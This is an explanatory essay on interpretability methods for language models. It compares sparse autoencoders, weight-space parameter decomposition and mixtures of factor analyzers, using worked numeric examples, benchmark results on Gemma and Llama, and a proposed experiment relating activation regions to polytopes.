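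One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the decision rested on several failed applications and a growing list of flaws, not just this experiment. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. This seems the stronger argument against the original ambition of listing all of a model's concepts, but it is weaker against using SAEs to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means, which both sides still thought worthwhile.

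Another participant in the exchange with Marks compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people make partial sense of data without revealing the "true" directions a model uses. Marks agreed. On this view, SAEs and polytope groups are more alike than they appear in the 2022 debate.

SAEs remained in wide use in 2026. Chanin called them a core interpretability tool in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), but found that two measures in the standard SAE test suite were too unreliable to use. Some apparent progress in SAE design may therefore come from noise in the tests.

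### From activations to weights

Braun and Sharkey had meanwhile begun to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, from January 2025, treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. For example, one component, spread over several layers, might store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that component should change the output only for inputs that require this fact.

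The method also trains the components so that each input needs as few of them as possible and each component is simple, which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including the one from the superposition experiments. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs, and in May 2026 *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version also decomposed the attention layers, which the polytope proposal had left as an open problem.

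If a ReLU neuron is off, its weights contribute nothing to the output, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats them as an example of parameters that a network isn't using. But those weights can still matter, because some of them may be keeping the neuron off.

In the three-neuron network, for example, the third neuron has a pre-activation of −0.5 at the input (−1, 1.5), so it is off, and the output is 1.5. If we remove both of its incoming weights, its pre-activation falls to −1 and the output stays the same. If we remove only the weight from x₁, its pre-activation rises to 0.5, the neuron switches on and the output drops to 0.5. The 2026 method guards against this by searching for the most damaging combination of removals. It can treat parts as unused only if the output survives every combination. This test also identifies the weight that keeps the third neuron off, while an activation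 pattern records only that the neuron is off.

Parameter components keep the polytope proposal's ideas that each input uses only part of the network and that a description has to account for thresholds. They drop its regions, Hamming distances and clustering. They also avoid the long list of maps, because many inputs can share a component, much as the maps of all seven regions in the example are sums of the same three rank-one parts. Sharkey describes the approach as a way to solve problems that SAEs left unsolved, and says it keeps most of the ideas of the SAE period.

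The main obstacle now is the amount of computation required. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) that decomposing a large model in this way would take vast amounts of it. They propose decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large component. From a four-block transformer, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that controls how web pages look.

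## Regions and dictionaries compared in language models

While Sharkey and others moved from activations to weights, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) returned to regions. In *From Directions to Regions*, they divided the activation spaces of two language models into thousands of regions and compared these with SAEs. Their method uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied to language models. Three of the researchers had earlier built dictionaries from groups of neurons.

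### A centre and an offset

An MFA describes an activation vector by the region it lies in and its offset from that region's centre. For region k, the model is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre, and the R columns of Wₖ span the directions in which activations in that region mostly vary. The R coordinates in z follow a standard normal distribution. The noise ε is independent across dimensions, with variances Ψ that all regions share. Each region is therefore a cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, typically stretched in a few directions and thin in the rest. Rotating the columns of Wₖ within their subspace leaves the cloud unchanged, so the unit to interpret is the whole subspace rather than any single column.

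Training adjusts the centres, the subspaces, the noise and each region's share πₖ of the data to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The probability that x belongs to region k is then

Rₖ(x) = πₖ p(x | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(x | j).

Suppose two regions in the plane have equal shares and a noise variance of 1 in each dimension. Region A has its centre at (0, 0) and W = (3, 0), so it stretches horizontally. Region B has its centre at (6, 0) and W = (0, 3), so it stretches vertically. The point (4, 0) is closer to B's centre, but it has a 77 per cent probability of belonging to A, because A stretches in that direction and B doesn't. In region A, the model estimates z as 1.2, which gives an offset of 3.6 from the centre and leaves 0.4 as noise.

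The boundary between A and B is a hyperbola, and A is the more likely region on both sides of B. So MFA regions, unlike polytopes, can have curved sides and consist of separate pieces.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each MFA on 100 million residual stream activations, starting from centres that k-means had found in a sample of 4 million. Each region has a centre and ten directions (R = 10), so the largest MFAs contain 352,000 vectors. The public SAEs in the comparison had about 65,000 entries for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

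### Narrow and broad regions

Some regions are narrow and cover a single word or a fixed phrase. One region in Llama contains the token "National" in different contexts. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely to come next. Adding an offset along one of the region's directions favours "League" and "Hockey", while an offset along another favours "Committee" and "Congress". A narrow region in Gemma contains "developing" and has separate directions for developing symptoms, developing countries and developing drugs.

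Each broad region covers a theme. In one region about genres of fiction, the centre favours "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance", while individual directions favour fantasy, television series or spy stories.

Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify a sample of 600 regions. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew as the number of regions increased, but in Llama most regions were still broad at 32,000. Directions more often reflected form, such as punctuation or capital letters, in narrow regions and meaning in broad ones. This second result is less certain because human annotators agreed perfectly on whether a region was broad or narrow, but only weakly on what its directions captured (κ = 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

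One concept can also occupy several regions, so a list of regions has to mention some concepts many times, as Black and colleagues expected for polytope groups. Emotion, for example, covers a neighbourhood in which happiness and surprise have their own regions. The distances between centres at least suggest which regions belong together. In the MFAs with 8,000 regions, 61 per cent of the regions checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent with all three. Without the rate for randomly chosen regions, it's hard to know how much of this comes from closeness.

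### What counted as interpretable

Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with SAEs by taking 50 activations per method and splitting each reconstruction into parts. An MFA reconstruction has two parts, the centre and the offset, and an SAE reconstruction has one part for each active entry. They judged whether each part was interpretable, then divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

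The gap is large, but the two figures come from different procedures. For the offset, graduate students compared the activation's nearest neighbours in the region's subspace with the farthest points. The offset counted as interpretable if the neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the distant points. For an SAE entry, a language model judged whether an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, was relevant to the token in its context. A poor description therefore counted against an entry even if the entry had a clear meaning. Students largely agreed with the language model (κ = 0.61), but this doesn't show that the descriptions were good.

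The students also judged the ten dimensions of an offset together, while the language model judged SAE entries separately. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when several entries together represent a curved concept, any one of them can seem meaningless or misleading on its own. Applying the neighbour test to whole SAE codes would make the comparison fairer.

Weighting by length probably helps MFAs too. Rumbelow (2026) points out in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that residual stream activations share a large common component. An MFA's centre includes this component, whereas an SAE can put it in the decoder's constant term, which this score leaves out. If a centre has length 30 and an offset has length 10, a good label for the centre guarantees a score of at least 0.75, even if most of the centre's length comes from the common component.

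Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) give a simpler description than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and it is sometimes more accurate. In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the SAE had lower reconstruction error at Gemma's layer 6 and Llama's layer 22. The largest MFA did better at Gemma's layer 18, with an error of 4.48 against the SAE's 4.60, and all three MFAs did better at Llama's layer 8. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless write that SAEs had lower error in every setting.

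### Finding a variable and changing it

Other tests measured whether researchers could use a method's parts to isolate one variable in the model and change it. RAVEL tests facts about places, such as a city's continent. MCQA, a multiple-choice test, tests a pointer to the position of the right answer. For MFAs and SAEs, a learned mask selects the parts that best match the variable, and the researchers intervene only on those. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PCA is principal component analysis, DBM learns a mask with supervision, and DAS is the strongest supervised method.

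| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
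| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFAs beat SAEs in every row. However, Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs to the benchmark's own training data, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. These MFAs had 25 to 250 regions, fewer than the large ones described above. An MFA fitted mainly to facts about places can use all its regions for them. The table shows results from the best layers, and SAEs can score higher at other layers. At Gemma's layer 8, for example, the MFA scored 56.0 on continents and the SAE scored 66.7.

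They then tested on Gemma whether the centres or the offsets carried the information. With only the centres, accuracy barely changed on the three RAVEL variables, at 86, 64 and 59 per cent, but fell from 80 to 39 per cent on answer position. They conclude that the region largely captures facts such as a city's continent, while the answer-position pointer also depends on variation within regions.

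In a further control, however, a single factor analysis matched the MFA on RAVEL. It has only one centre, so its region can't carry any information about the input. The continent can therefore be read from either the region or one global subspace, and the MFA's lead over SAEs on these tasks isn't evidence that activation space needs dividing.

On the answer position task, the single factor analysis reached only about 35 per cent on both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 per cent on Gemma and 74.3 per cent on Llama, and on Llama it beat the MFA. The single factor analysis may have failed because it had too few directions (at most 50).

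### Steering by position

Shafran and colleagues steered a model by moving an activation x part of the way to a region's centre μ, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ. With SAEs, they instead added a multiple of a dictionary entry's direction to the activation. The model then continued the phrase "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept.

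MFAs outperformed SAEs in most settings. Their median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, where layer 8 lowered the average. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results. The MFAs' lead came from the concept ratings, since their text was slightly less fluent on average. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, beat both methods.

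The MFA's lead was smaller in a preliminary test at Gemma's layer 18, which used a separate sample of 100 regions and 100 SAE entries. The mean scores were 0.24 for the largest MFA and 0.195 for the SAE. The MFA's score fell to 0.124 when the researchers added the centre to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it, so a centre evidently works as a location rather than as a direction to add.

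Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, found something similar for concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. They compared ten methods, including MFAs and SAEs, on four models. Subspaces offset from the origin steered the models more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Much of this advantage came from the offset, though no method consistently beat prompting.

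### A mixture is not a sum

The most serious objection to MFAs is that they can't represent two concepts that are fully present at once. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out that an MFA assumes each activation comes from one region. If it gives weight to several regions, it averages them. The paper's coauthors include Atticus Geiger, who also coauthored the MFA study, and Sharkey.

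Suppose the region for "duck" is centred at (2, 0) and the region for "sunshine" at (0, 2). If the network combines concepts by adding them, a duck in sunshine is at (2, 2). Averaging the two centres equally gives (1, 1), and no other weighted average is closer to (2, 2). The mixture of factor analysers (MFA) therefore needs a separate region for ducks in sunshine, as clustering does.

Fel and colleagues tested a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) and a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial vectors, each the sum of a few points on lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The MFA recovered 38 per cent of the variance in the separate contributions, and the SAE recovered 53 per cent. Adding the MFA's subspaces instead of averaging them raised its score to 88 per cent, so it had found the subspaces fairly well but combined them badly. The test favours additive methods because the vectors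 were built as sums, and it is still unclear how far real activations fit that description.

Their own method, the block-sparse featurizer, recovered 93 to 97 per cent. It replaces each direction in an SAE's dictionary with a small subspace, called a block, so that a concept can have several dimensions, and it still adds up the few blocks that are active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same unit. In DINOv3, an image model, blocks described activations in fewer bits than SAEs did, and most blocks used two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, a single block covered all the curve orientations that are split across the curve detectors.

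Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, uses simpler regions. It reads a stream of activations and starts a new region whenever an activation is too far from every stored example. It then assigns each activation to the nearest example by angle, after subtracting a common centre. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the regions achieved an AUROC of 0.937 at detecting which texts contained a concept, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE baseline and 0.946 for directions fitted to labelled examples. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE entries, so their selection is unlikely to have favoured regions.

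But the detector scored each token by its cosine similarity to a region's average, which treats the average as a direction and ignores the region's boundary. This is good evidence that clustering can find useful directions with little compute, but it provides little evidence about regions as units.

Rumbelow also describes how such regions split at finer resolutions. Colour words might first form one region per colour, then divide by language, and then by grammatical role. The number of regions multiplies, but no region represents language or grammar alone. Editing with 203 regions was also weak, scoring at most 0.06 on RAVEL for changing an intended attribute.

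### Where activations lie and where neurons switch

None of these methods uses the network's thresholds. Like an ordinary SAE, an MFA learns only from activation vectors. Replacing all the later layers with random weights would move every polytope boundary those layers create but leave the MFA unchanged. The success of MFAs therefore supports regions as units of description, but it doesn't test whether polytopes are the right regions.

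Regions can also be defined by a model's output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines them by which next token gets the highest score. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. They took the activation after the first layer, gradually changed it from one prompt's to another's, and measured the change in the last layer. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Untrained models had no such plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size.

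In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of last-layer gates, the parts of gated neurons that act as smooth thresholds, changed sign during an interpolation that seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. A stable region therefore appears to contain an enormous number of polytopes that lead to almost the same output. Such a region resembles Black and colleagues' polytope group, although Janiak and colleagues identified the regions from outputs, not from activation patterns. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Fitting MFAs to a Gemma model's activations did reveal many meaningful regions, so activations may form clusters even where the output has no clear plateaus.

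Nobody appears to have tested whether MFA regions coincide with groups of polytopes. An experiment could work as follows.

1. Fit an MFA to the normalised vectors that enter one MLP block, so that only the block's own weights determine their on/off patterns.
2. Choose pairs of vectors that are equally far apart, some from the same region and some from different regions.
3. Count the gates whose signs differ within each pair, giving more weight to gates with a larger effect on the block's output. Double flips can't occur within one block, so the count is complete.
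4. Repeat the count with random weights in the block.

If training places thresholds between the regions, two activations from different regions should differ in more gates than two from the same region, and this gap should shrink or vanish with random weights. If the gap is the same with trained and random weights, it comes from how the activations are arranged, not from where training put the thresholds.

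A second measurement would test whether a gated block applies nearly the same affine map throughout each region. We could fix every gate at its value for the region's centre, which makes the block affine, and compare its output with the original block's. The fixed block should match the original much more closely for vectors inside the region than for vectors outside it at the same distance from the centre. If it matched equally well for both, distance alone would explain how closely the outputs match, and knowing the region's boundary would not help predict it.
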